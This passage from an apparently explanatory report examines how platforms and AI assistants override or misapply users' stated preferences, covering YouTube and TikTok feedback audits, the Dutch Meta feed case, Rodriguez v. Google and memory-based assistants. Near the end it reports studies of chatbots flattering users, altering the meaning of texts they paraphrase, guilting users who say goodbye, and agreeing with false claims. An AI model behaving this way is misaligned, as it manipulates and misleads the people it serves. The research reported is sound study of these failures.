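This reply is partly fair, because someone who presses "Not interested" on one video about Ukraine may still want news of the war, and Mozilla would count the next similar video as a mistake. Mozilla concedes that a single press needn't suppress a whole topic, and that what people watched afterwards may have justified some of the recommendations. Recommending a similar video overrides the user's stated preference only if she meant to reject the whole topic, which the button gave her no way to specify.

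YouTube's reply doesn't undermine the experiment, because Mozilla assigned the signals at random and could therefore measure their effects without knowing how YouTube works internally. The reply also confirms the volunteers' main complaint, which was that they couldn't get rid of a subject. Echo chambers are a reasonable worry with political news, but a poor reason to keep showing gruesome horror clips to someone who has rejected them.

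The clearest overrides in the study involve "Don't recommend channel", the button whose meaning is least open to dispute. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. Pressing the button cut this to about 0.1%, when it should have been zero. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

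The extension also made it easier to complain, because it took one click instead of the two or more that YouTube's own menus required. Excluding the heaviest users of feedback, volunteers with the extra button sent 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 for those without it. When a ranker receives few complaints, some users may therefore still be unhappy but unwilling to go through the menus.

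### Later audits of "Not interested"

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, came to a much more favourable view of the "Not interested" button, which did worst in Mozilla's study. They used sock puppets, accounts that software operates as if it were a person. Each one watched 40 videos on a topic, such as antitheism or the American political right, and then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic by a single method. Pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the YouTube homepage. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77%, and "Don't recommend channel" removed only 49%, because videos from other channels on the topic kept appearing.

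Both teams collected their data within nine months of each other, so a change at YouTube isn't the most likely explanation for the difference. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and carried on watching as usual. The sock puppets pressed buttons up to 40 times on a single topic and watched nothing else meanwhile. Liu and colleagues also note that Mozilla's volunteers could use YouTube's own buttons alongside the extension, which would make the groups less distinct. Few people would reject one topic as persistently as the sock puppets did, so Mozilla's figures are probably closer to what an ordinary user got from a few presses, and the 88% to what a very determined user could achieve.

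The 88% also applies only to the homepage. None of the methods significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations beside a playing video, and Mozilla also found the signals it tested less effective there. This may be because the video on screen predicts the next click so well that older complaints hardly affect the ranking. The sock-puppet study used only five puppets for each method and topic, so it could have missed modest effects.

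In a survey that accompanied the audit, 44% of American adults who use YouTube did not know that "Not interested" existed. Those who had used "Don't recommend channel" rated its effectiveness at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for "Not interested". They may have noticed that the channel was gone without noticing that similar ones had replaced it.

The most recent audit concerns TikTok, which relies more on viewing behaviour than most platforms do. Researchers at Northeastern University wanted to test complaints that TikTok didn't retain the preferences people expressed with its "Not interested" button (Northeastern Global News, 2026). *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting, each with six new accounts.

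In the first phase of each experiment, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching only those on the topic. The researchers then made several clones of the account by replaying its viewing history to TikTok from other accounts. For the next 200 videos, some clones skipped everything. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested". In the final phase, half of each group went back to watching videos on the topic.

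Both skipping and pressing the button reduced how much of the topic TikTok showed. The button usually worked better, even though the clones that pressed it had watched the videos they rejected. TikTok was therefore receiving a favourable signal from their behaviour and an unfavourable statement about the same video, and in most cases the statement outweighed the behaviour.

The effect often didn't last once the accounts began watching again. Many of their feeds filled up with the topic, though less often for sports betting than for cooking or fitness. Together with the YouTube audit, this suggests that feedback buttons have more influence than Mozilla's study implied, but that users may have to keep using them. TikTok users also have to find the button, which appears when they open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

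Whether TikTok was wrong to bring the topic back depends on why the user resumed watching. If she gave up cooking videos in January and enjoys them again in March, her preference has changed and the feed should include them. Someone who is trying to stop betting might watch three betting videos late at night and wish the next morning that the app had not offered a fourth. The audit used scripted accounts, which have no preferences, so it can show how TikTok responds to renewed viewing but not which response would have been right.

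### When behaviour misreports what people want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness can still serve them badly if it assumes that they want whatever they consume. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she is hoping that someone will take it away.

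In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item in her feed has an average value of $v$ to the reflective self, who could get $W$ by spending the time on something else. After each item there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. But each item also has a probability $p$ of appealing to her impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one without thinking.

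She will on average want $1/(1-q)$ items and then watch another $p/(1-p)$ on impulse. The expected length of a session, $L$, and its net value to her reflective self, $U$, are therefore

$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - W\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The last term is the time she loses to items she didn't want. Suppose that $v=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, so that she wants five items. Making the feed more tempting then has these effects:

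| Probability of impulse, $p$ | Items watched | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 16.5 | −1.5 |

In the last row, the user's reflective self foresees that opening the app will leave her worse off, so she stops using it. A company tracking session length would see her sessions lengthen steadily until she deleted her account. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who give up a platform altogether are often among its heaviest users.

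Longer sessions can also mean that the feed has become more satisfying. If $q$ rose to 0.9 with no impulsive viewing, she would watch ten items and get a value of 20. She would also watch ten items if $q$ stayed at 0.8 and $p$ rose to about 0.83, but the value would be 5. Session length alone can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can a test of two versions of the feed if the company picks the winner by engagement.

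Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend ignoring behaviour, because platforms can safely show people more of what they consume when they value it and don't just find it hard to resist. They suggest that platforms collect a little more data to find out which kind of content they are serving, and reconsider features such as autoplay, which do more harm when the content is hard to resist.

The model rests on the assumption that the reflective self's preferences should prevail. That is easy to accept for someone who regrets a lost evening, but the research on regret in the previous section suggests that people can also come to wish they had been less prudent. Users also don't always reflect before they press a button. A user may hit "Not interested" in a moment of irritation with a video whose argument she would, on reflection, have wanted to hear.

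### Ranking Twitter by what users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues directly measured the gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter (now X). They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

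Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the ranking chose expressed much more anger and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Across all subjects, its tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so for politics at least, more use did not mean that people were getting what they said they wanted.

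Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, −1 if not and 0 if indifferent, and kept the top ten. This timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A platform that faithfully followed what users say they want might make their feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided, which is the danger YouTube raised in its reply to Mozilla.

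The experiment's design may partly explain the drawback. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, and half had been selected for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, hostile tweets became much rarer and readers did not see more from their own side. This change overrode no stated preferences, because it applied only when a participant had expressed no preference between two tweets.

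These stated preferences were also unusually reliable, because participants judged specific tweets they had just read, which is easier than predicting what they will want next month. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and X has since rebuilt its feed, so the effect sizes may no longer hold.

### When behaviour is the better guide

People sometimes describe the taste they wish they had. Someone who tells a film service that she likes documentaries may mean that she would like to be a person who watches them. If she comes home tired every evening and enjoys watching comedies, a service that offers her only documentaries follows her stated preference but makes her evenings less enjoyable.

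Psychologists have also found that people are poor at predicting what they will enjoy. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews this work, including an experiment in which people predicted their reaction to an event better when told how a stranger had reacted to it than when given information about the event itself. Collaborative filtering, the standard method of recommendation, similarly predicts what one person will like from the reactions of people with similar tastes.

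Stated intentions can also add little to predictions based on past behaviour. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight language models predict the choices of 42 people in a repeated game where players could promise to cooperate and then defect. The models distinguished cooperation from defection well using past decisions alone, and adding the players' conversations brought no detectable gain. When players announced a choice that they had not yet made in that game, they kept their word 40% of the time, but the models that saw the conversation put the probability at 69%.

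However, unlike a player, who has a reason to bluff, a viewer gains nothing by misleading her film service. The result applies best to statements that contradict everything a person has done so far. Some of these are sincere changes of mind and others are resolutions the person may not keep, so a system shouldn't assume that all of them will last.

Chen and colleagues found that members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, predicted their own ratings better than recommender systems did. The site asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the member's forecast to all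 the information from the recommenders reduced the squared error by 26%.

The forecasts did almost as well for films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen, which suggests that members weren't simply rating films to match their forecasts. In these cases the forecast could not have influenced the rating, though a faint memory of the film might have influenced the forecast. A more serious limitation is that people mostly rate what they chose to watch, and the site had collected 26,020 forecasts to get those 551 cases. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this and reached the same conclusion.

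The recommenders were more competitive at ordering films, which is most of what a ranker has to do. Given two films that a member later rated differently, the member's own forecasts ordered them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained recommenders. That difference could be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members or better.

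Behaviour is a good guide when there is plenty of it, and a person's forecast adds most when she is considering a particular item. Her forecasts about other films couldn't replace her forecast about the one she was considering, which is a reason not to rely on a list of interests from years ago. Asking about every item isn't practical, since users left 98.8% of MovieLens's three million prompts unanswered.

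### Preferences in the user's own words

A button press doesn't show why the user pressed it. A user who rejects a betting video might dislike the presenter or be trying to quit gambling, and the ranker has to infer which. If the recommender could read text, she could explain her reason in writing.

In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared predictions from three kinds of data: records of users' interactions with items, free-form text describing each user's preferences, and a table of features a language model extracted from that text. When there were few interactions, the text gave substantially better predictions than collaborative filtering. It remained competitive as users' histories grew, and combinations of the three did best. An earlier Google paper, *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, also found that language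 models could compete with collaborative filtering for users with little history when given only a description of those users' tastes.

These results weaken the argument for ranking behaviour above words because it predicts preferences more accurately. Stated preferences may have seemed weak partly because of how recommenders collected them, such as through lists of genres and thumbs-down buttons. But Cruz and colleagues measured how well text predicts preferences, not whether a recommender does what a user asks.

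*CTRL-Rec* (2025) is a design for the latter. A language model judges how well items fit requests that users might type, and a smaller model learns to reproduce those judgments quickly enough for a live service. A user's request can affect both which items the system retrieves and how it ranks them. If the user in the first example asked for no more betting videos, the system could exclude many of them before computing the weighted sum.

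According to *SteerEval* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), it is unsettled whether recommenders built on written profiles respond properly when a user edits her profile. They could, for example, fail by matching profiles to items that use similar words, in which case writing "no more betting videos" might bring her more of them.

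## Interfaces that undo a user's choice

A user can find the right control, use it correctly and still lose her choice. Until January 2026, if someone in the Netherlands set Instagram to show posts from the accounts she followed, newest first, the app returned her to the feed personalised by its owner, Meta, when she closed and reopened it.

Meta's software could do this without any evidence about her tastes. At most, the design rests on an assumption that anyone who reopens the app no longer wants the feed she chose, which a Dutch court found implausible. More accurate predictions wouldn't fix a design like this, because it doesn't depend on predictions.

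### What counts as a dark pattern

Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interfaces that trick people into doing things they didn't mean to do. In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues define them as design choices that benefit an online service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into unintended and potentially harmful decisions. They searched about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 examples, including countdown timers for offers that stayed open after the timer ran out.

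*The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray et al., 2018) sorts dark patterns into five types. Nagging repeatedly interrupts the user with the same request. Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, and sneaking hides or delays information the user would want. Interface interference makes one option more prominent than another, for example by putting a bright button beside a faint link. Forced action requires the user to do something unrelated, such as creating an account, before continuing.

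European law uses a similar idea but doesn't require intent. The definition in the preamble to the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers practices that impair users' ability to make autonomous and informed choices "either on purpose or in effect", as quoted in *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper.

These designs can change many people's decisions. For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value. About 11% accepted when they could just say yes or no. Acceptance rose to 26% with mild dark patterns, such as labelling "accept" as the recommended option, and to 42% with aggressive ones, which included making people wait through several screens before they could decline. The participants had no earlier preference on record, so the experiment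 can't show how quickly friction leads people to abandon a choice they have already made.

### Resetting, hiding, asking again and making the choice worse

When an app resets a user's choice, only people who don't want the default have to do extra work. If an Instagram user opened the app ten times a day and needed two taps each time to restore the feed she had chosen, keeping it for a year would take 7,300 taps, while someone content with Meta's feed would need none.

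Hiding a choice has a similar effect, except that some users never find the control. According to Bits of Freedom, the Dutch digital rights group that sued Meta, the company put the alternative feed behind a logo. Users who found it lost direct access to features such as private messages, which made the chosen option worse. A user who returns to the personalised feed may only want her messages, but she appears to have changed her mind. If Meta counted such returns as evidence of what people prefer, it would be measuring the effect of its own design.

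Asking again works when the two possible answers don't last equally long. Suppose an app requests a user's location every week, "Allow" is permanent, and "Not now" lasts until the following week. If she has a 5% chance each time of tapping "Allow" by mistake or out of weariness, the probability that she has done so after $n$ requests is

$$1-(0.95)^n.$$

The chance that the app has recorded consent is 40% after ten weeks and 93% after a year. The calculation treats each week as independent, which overstates the risk for someone who pays attention and is firmly opposed. But the app will eventually record consent from many people who said no every time they thought about it.

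An assistant that asks before overriding a setting can fall into the same pattern. If it offers to switch the traveller in Berlin to German and she declines, her refusal should stay in effect for as long as her acceptance would have.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained about Meta's feeds to the regulator in Ireland. As Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, recounts, Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in Amsterdam after talks with the company failed. It used a fast procedure that produces provisional rulings, because a national election was due in October. Its case relied on three articles of the DSA:

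| Article | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | Don't deceive or manipulate users through the interface, or otherwise materially impair their ability to choose freely |
| 27(3) | Platforms with more than one way of ranking content | Let users select and change the ranking, with a control they can reach directly and easily where the content appears |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't use profiling |

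Profiling here means using personal data to predict what someone will want to see. Meta offered a feed without profiling, so the main dispute was whether users could find that feed and keep it.

The court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* gives the fullest account of its reasoning. The court reasoned that a user has to take action to select the feed without profiling, so her choice is probably deliberate. Moving to another part of the app isn't a deliberate choice to undo it. The reset therefore makes her choose "again and again", which the court thought would cause choice fatigue and infringe her autonomy. It found this incompatible with Article 27(3) and with the ban on manipulative design in Article 25.

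The court considered it plausible that the reset wears users down, which was enough for a provisional ruling, though it didn't measure anyone's fatigue. The 7,300 taps suggest why the court found this plausible, but we don't know how many people gave up on the chronological feed because of the reset and how many simply preferred Meta's feed.

A user who tires of a lasting choice can reverse it once with the same control, whereas under the reset, a user who still wants the chronological feed has to restore it at every visit. The reset may suit some people who want the chronological feed only for a few minutes, to check the news, and would be annoyed to find it there the next day. Most users may also be happier with a personalised feed. In the Twitter experiment described earlier, participants slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking had picked. Because it is uncertain what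 people want, there is reason to offer both "for now" and "always" and let them say which they mean.

Meta had two weeks to carry out two orders. It had to preserve a user's choice when she moved around the platform or restarted it. It also had to make the option easy to reach on Facebook's homepage, on Instagram's homepage on Android, and in the short-video section of both services.

DLA Piper notes that the court didn't rule on the complaint that removing features from the chronological feed was also a dark pattern, because Bits of Freedom hadn't asked for a specific order about that. The ruling therefore stops a company from resetting a user's choice but doesn't settle how much worse the company may make the option she chose.

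### The redesign, the appeal and the penalty

Meta argued that the orders should expire after the election and that it would need six to twelve months to carry them out. It asked to postpone them until 31 January 2026, and Bits of Freedom (2025) reports that a judge gave it until 31 December. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January. About 4% of users didn't get them for at least two more months, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

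On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). Meta had by then withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the DSA, though it said it still disagreed and would contest the finding in full proceedings. The remaining dispute was mostly about whether the case was urgent. The judges thought it was, because the alleged violation was continuing and affected people's freedom to gather information. They also noted that 4% of users, though a small percentage, is a lot of people.

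Bits of Freedom lost on another point. It had argued that a small "v" beside the "For You" label on Instagram's iPhone app didn't make it clear enough that another feed was available. The court accepted Meta's explanation that people recognise the symbol as a downward arrow that opens a menu. An option can therefore satisfy the law even if it is one tap away and the company could have made it more obvious.

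The court also raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. Meta must make a penalty payment to Bits of Freedom of €100,000 for each day, or part of a day, on which it fails to comply. Under the old cap, the total would have stopped growing after 50 days of non-compliance, and now it would stop after 100. Bits of Freedom had asked for a cap of €100 million, or 1,000 days. Golunova misleadingly calls the original penalty a fine, which is a punishment for a past violation, and EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026) mentions an increase "to 10 million euros", which could give the impression that Meta already owes that sum.

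Bits of Freedom reported in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026) that Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders, although the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. Meta's cassation appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court was still pending. The court will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reassess the facts.

The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. Meta maintains that it complies with the DSA, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026), and has argued that the issue belongs with the European Commission and other European regulators. On a related point, the Dutch government told parliament, in an answer published by Officiële bekendmakingen, that the ruling applies existing European rules and doesn't create a stricter national one. The EU's Court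 of Justice has final authority over what those rules mean. Fabbri points out that the Commission has not yet officially interpreted Article 27(3), so companies have little guidance besides this case.

Fabbri also asks whether people will use the control now that it works. If few do, that would weaken the claim that the reset was overriding what many people wanted, but those who choose the chronological feed would still be entitled to keep it.

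### Global Privacy Control

When a user doesn't want websites to sell her data, her choice may last on each site, unlike the Instagram user's, but she has to make it on thousands of them. Global Privacy Control lets her state it once. Her browser then adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request it sends to a website, which tells the site not to sell her personal data or share it for certain kinds of advertising.

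California's privacy regulations require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to treat this signal as a valid opt-out. Suppose a user once allowed a recipe site to sell her data and later turned on the signal. The site has to obey the signal, but it may tell her about the conflict and ask whether she still consents. If she says yes, it may ignore the signal for as long as it recognises her. A site can't treat the later absence of a signal as permission, which matters to someone who borrows a computer with a different browser.

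People usually expect a specific instruction to prevail over a general one, as when the traveller asks for a single answer in German. In California, the general instruction prevails until the user confirms the exception. This is sensible if one mistake is harder to undo than the other. A site that wrongly withholds a user's data from advertisers can sell it later, but a site that wrongly sells the data can't easily get it back. The rule also means the site doesn't have to guess which choice the user remembers making.

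Loyalty schemes get different treatment. If a shop's discount programme depends on selling her data, obeying the signal would remove her from it, so the shop may ask whether she wants to leave. It may keep her enrolled unless she confirms. If the shop never asks, it has to obey the signal.

Some people send the signal without having heard of it, because Brave, a browser designed for privacy, sends it by default. Like the language list that browsers send, the signal can therefore reflect a choice of software rather than a considered statement. But picking a browser because it promises privacy is much better evidence of someone's views on data sales than a phone that arrived in English is of their preferred language.

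A signal also needs enforcement. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. From January 2027, a new state law will require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

### Rodriguez v. Google

Google kept collecting some data from people who had switched off its Web & App Activity setting or the supplementary setting for activity in other companies' apps. In *Rodriguez v. Google*, a class action that began in 2020, both sides accepted that Google collected the data but disagreed about what the settings controlled.

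The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how the collection worked. Many apps include Google code that helps their developers see how people use the app and respond to advertisements. When someone used one of these apps, the code sent Google information about her activity and an identifier for her device. Google's system then checked her settings and, if the switch was off, stored the information under the device identifier, in a log separate from the one tied to her Google account.

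Google argued that it had honoured the choice, because the switch controlled only what it saved in a user's account. The wording on the page was about saving data "in your Google Account". But the page described the supplementary setting as covering activity from apps that use Google services, and did not make clear that turning it off would only detach the data from the user's name. Judge Richard Seeborg found the wording ambiguous enough for a jury to decide.

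Google's employees had noticed the problem. One wrote that teams shouldn't use the data at all when the setting was off, because most users expected them not to. Internal messages described the company as "intentionally vague" because the truth "could sound alarming to users". Google replied that these were ordinary suggestions for improving a product, some from people unfamiliar with the setting.

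In September 2025, the jury sided with the users on two privacy claims and awarded them about $425.7 million. Their lawyers had asked for $31 billion. The jury rejected a third claim, under a computer-access law, and awarded no punitive damages. The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026) reports that the class has 98 million people, which makes the award about $4.34 each before lawyers' fees. Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* quotes Google's response that when people turn off personalisation, "we honor that choice".

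The users then asked the court to stop the collection and to make Google give up a further $2.36 billion in profits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both requests in its *Order Denying Motion for Equitable Relief* (January 2026). Judge Seeborg reasoned that Google had broken the law by misleading people about the collection, which was not illegal in itself, and that it had changed the notice above its privacy settings after the trial. The notice now warns that "regardless of these settings", Google can collect and use data that isn't associated with the user's account.

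Google therefore fixed the legal problem by changing the switch's description, but users still can't use the switch to stop the collection. Seeborg wrote of the new arrangement that "the user has no say". People who read the notice will no longer be deceived, but those who turned the switch off years ago, expecting it to stop the tracking, have no particular reason to return to the page.

In late August 2026, Seeborg denied Google's motion for judgment in its favour and the users' request for a new trial, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026). Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September, as MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reports, so a higher court could still reverse the verdict. Interest had brought the total to $440 million by March, but nobody in the class has received any money.

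### Dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot can work against a user's choice through what it writes. *DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, tested 14 language models with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's own products, encouraging the user to keep chatting, flattering the user's opinions, presenting the model as human, producing harmful content, and sneaking. Other language models judged the answers and found one of these behaviours in 48% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%.

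Only some of the six are relevant to overriding preferences. Sneaking is the closest, since it covers cases where a user asks a model to rephrase or summarise a text and the model changes its meaning. It was also the most common, at 79%. If someone asks for a clearer version of her complaint to a landlord and gets a milder complaint, the model has replaced what she wanted to say. But the test results don't show whether training had made the model prefer mild opinions or whether it was just bad at paraphrasing. The company gains nothing obvious from either, so many of these cases wouldn't be dark patterns by Mathur and colleagues' definition.

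The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The categories are still useful for designing new tests.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined a clearer conflict with something the user had said. It studied how companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, respond when someone says goodbye. In more than a third of 1,200 farewells, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making her feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by as much as 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. An app that learned from those extra messages could easily infer that its users hadn't really wanted to leave.

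### Overrides for the user and overrides for the company

Three features help to separate an override that serves the user from one that serves the company: who gains from it, whether the company discloses it, and whether the user's correction lasts. The cases so far differ on all of them:

| Case | Who gains | Disclosure | Does a correction last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's feed before the redesign | Meta, if the profiled feed earns more from advertising | Users could see that the feed had changed back | No |
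| Google's collection before the trial | Google, advertisers and app developers | Misleading, according to the jury | No, the switch didn't stop it |
| Google's collection now | The same | A general notice above the settings | No |
| YouTube's dubbing before February 2026 | YouTube, and viewers who can't follow the original | Viewers could hear it | Often not |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | Teenagers, and OpenAI | An email and a prompt | Yes, for adults who verify their age |

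It matters who gains when an interface undoes a user's choice, but the answer is rarely simple. Bits of Freedom argues that Meta steers people to the profiled feed because it can show them more targeted advertising there. That is plausible, though some users like the feed too. Google benefited indirectly. Its data helped show advertisers that their ads worked, which encouraged them to buy more. But a Google witness testified that about 80% of advertisers also used outside services to check this. Seeborg didn't think the users had shown how much Google earned from the data.

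It is often easier to ask what the company would lose by keeping the user's choice. Meta could lose advertising income from everyone who kept the chronological feed. The maker of an assistant that answers the traveller in German against her wishes would apparently lose nothing by fixing it. A company that stands to lose money by following a user's stated preference should need stronger evidence before overriding it, because its estimate of what the user wants is more likely to be biased.

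Users need disclosure to be able to object, but Google's new notice shows that disclosure alone can achieve little. A user can now learn that the switch won't stop the collection, but she still can't stop it except by avoiding the apps that contain Google's code.

Whether a correction lasts is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check, since anyone can select a feed, close the app and open it again. Even so, Bits of Freedom found the testing laborious, because Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different versions to different people. The testers often couldn't tell whether they were looking at an experiment, a bug or a failure to comply. The DSA requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits, and the auditors can see more than outside testers can. A setting can also remain selected while having little effect, as some people found with YouTube's feedback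 buttons.

Some protective overrides should be hard to reverse for a while. The legal age of adulthood justifies ChatGPT's teen version, and a user's own request justifies making her wait a day before she can cancel a limit she set for herself. Meta had no such reason to discard users' choice of feed every time they closed the app.

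## How assistants with memory handle stated and inferred preferences

Assistants with memory more often use a preference where it doesn't belong than discard one that users wanted to keep, as Instagram did. Suppose the traveller in Berlin once told her assistant that she likes jokes in her messages, and it then opens her letter to the tax office with one. Researchers call applying a preference that the occasion rules out over-personalization. An assistant can also keep a preference that has lapsed, for example by planning marathon meals for someone who has already run the race.

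An assistant could make both mistakes less often by giving less weight to its memory, but it would ignore more preferences that still apply. Leaving the joke out of the tax letter respects what she probably meant, but an assistant that also dropped it from a birthday message would be overriding her stated preference.

### Memories that crowd out the question

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,700 questions from 20 simulated users, first without memory and then with each of four memory systems. They looked for three faults. The first is irrelevance, as when a user who often talks about cooking asks how two web protocols differ and the answer mentions her kitchen. The second is sycophancy, which includes agreeing with a false claim because it suits the user's interests. The third is repetition, where the assistant brings up the same personal details whatever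 the user asks.

Adding memory lowered the models' scores by between 26.2% and 61.1%. Some of this drop was inevitable, since the models without memory scored almost 100 out of 100 on unrelated questions, where an assistant that knows nothing about a user can't bring up her cooking. The results for sycophancy are more worrying. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it.

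The simplest memory system, which retrieves past passages that resemble the question, generally did the least harm. Systems that summarise conversations or build a profile of the user tended to do more. All of them retrieved memories even when nothing in the user's history was relevant. Better matching wouldn't fully solve this, because some questions resemble a user's interests without being about the user. On those questions, one system retrieved memories that were about 80% similar to the question, and they still misled models.

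Hu and colleagues also found that models put more than twice as much attention on each word of memory as on each word of the question. Attention measures how much a model draws on each part of its input, though it is only a rough guide to what determines the answer.

The researchers tried five remedies, such as having the model check each memory's relevance before answering. Some improved the over-personalization score by as much as 20% but lowered scores on a separate test of remembering facts about the user by up to 8.5%. The remedies that preserved recall improved the over-personalization score by at most 6.7%.

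### Deciding how much a preference should count

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) built a test called RPEval that sorts preferences into those the assistant should ignore, those that should support the answer, and the few that should dominate it. For example, if a user who likes music with a strong beat asks for something to help her sleep, the assistant should ignore that preference.

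The researchers asked people and models to classify one preference at a time, and told the models to consider whether it applied. The table gives the share of each group that they classified correctly:

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

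The models had the most trouble ignoring preferences. When given several preferences at once, people classified the whole set correctly 73% of the time, compared with 2% to 6% for the models.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, though their results are mixed. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst on single preferences.

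Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers how the user would have worded her request if she had wanted the preference to count. For each possible intention $i$, given her request $q$ and the stored memory $m$, it uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(i \mid q,m) \propto P(q \mid i,m)\,P(i \mid m).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that she would type those words if she had that intention. Someone who wanted sleep music with a pounding beat would probably have mentioned the beat, so a plain request for sleep music makes that intention less likely. The second factor is the probability of the intention given what the assistant remembers about her. Language models can't calculate either probability exactly, so RP-Reasoner has the model rank the possible intentions on each factor and picks the one with the best combined rank.

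RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases collected from a large commercial assistant's failures, compared with 48% for the unmodified model. Reminding the model to check whether its memories applied reduced the figure to 13%.

A similar instruction worked much better in formal letters. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the stored profiles of ten invented users and asked the models to write to recipients such as a tax official or a bank. One model greeted a loan officer as "Financial Wizard". Each profile had about 152 entries, including five style preferences, such as using emojis or signing off as "Rambo". Human annotators decided which preferences suited each letter.

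All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain their mistakes. They applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences that they should have left out. The lowest rate came from Mistral 7B, which also applied only half of the suitable ones. Yoon and colleagues then told four models to use only the preferences that suited the task:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | After the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | After the instruction |
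|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
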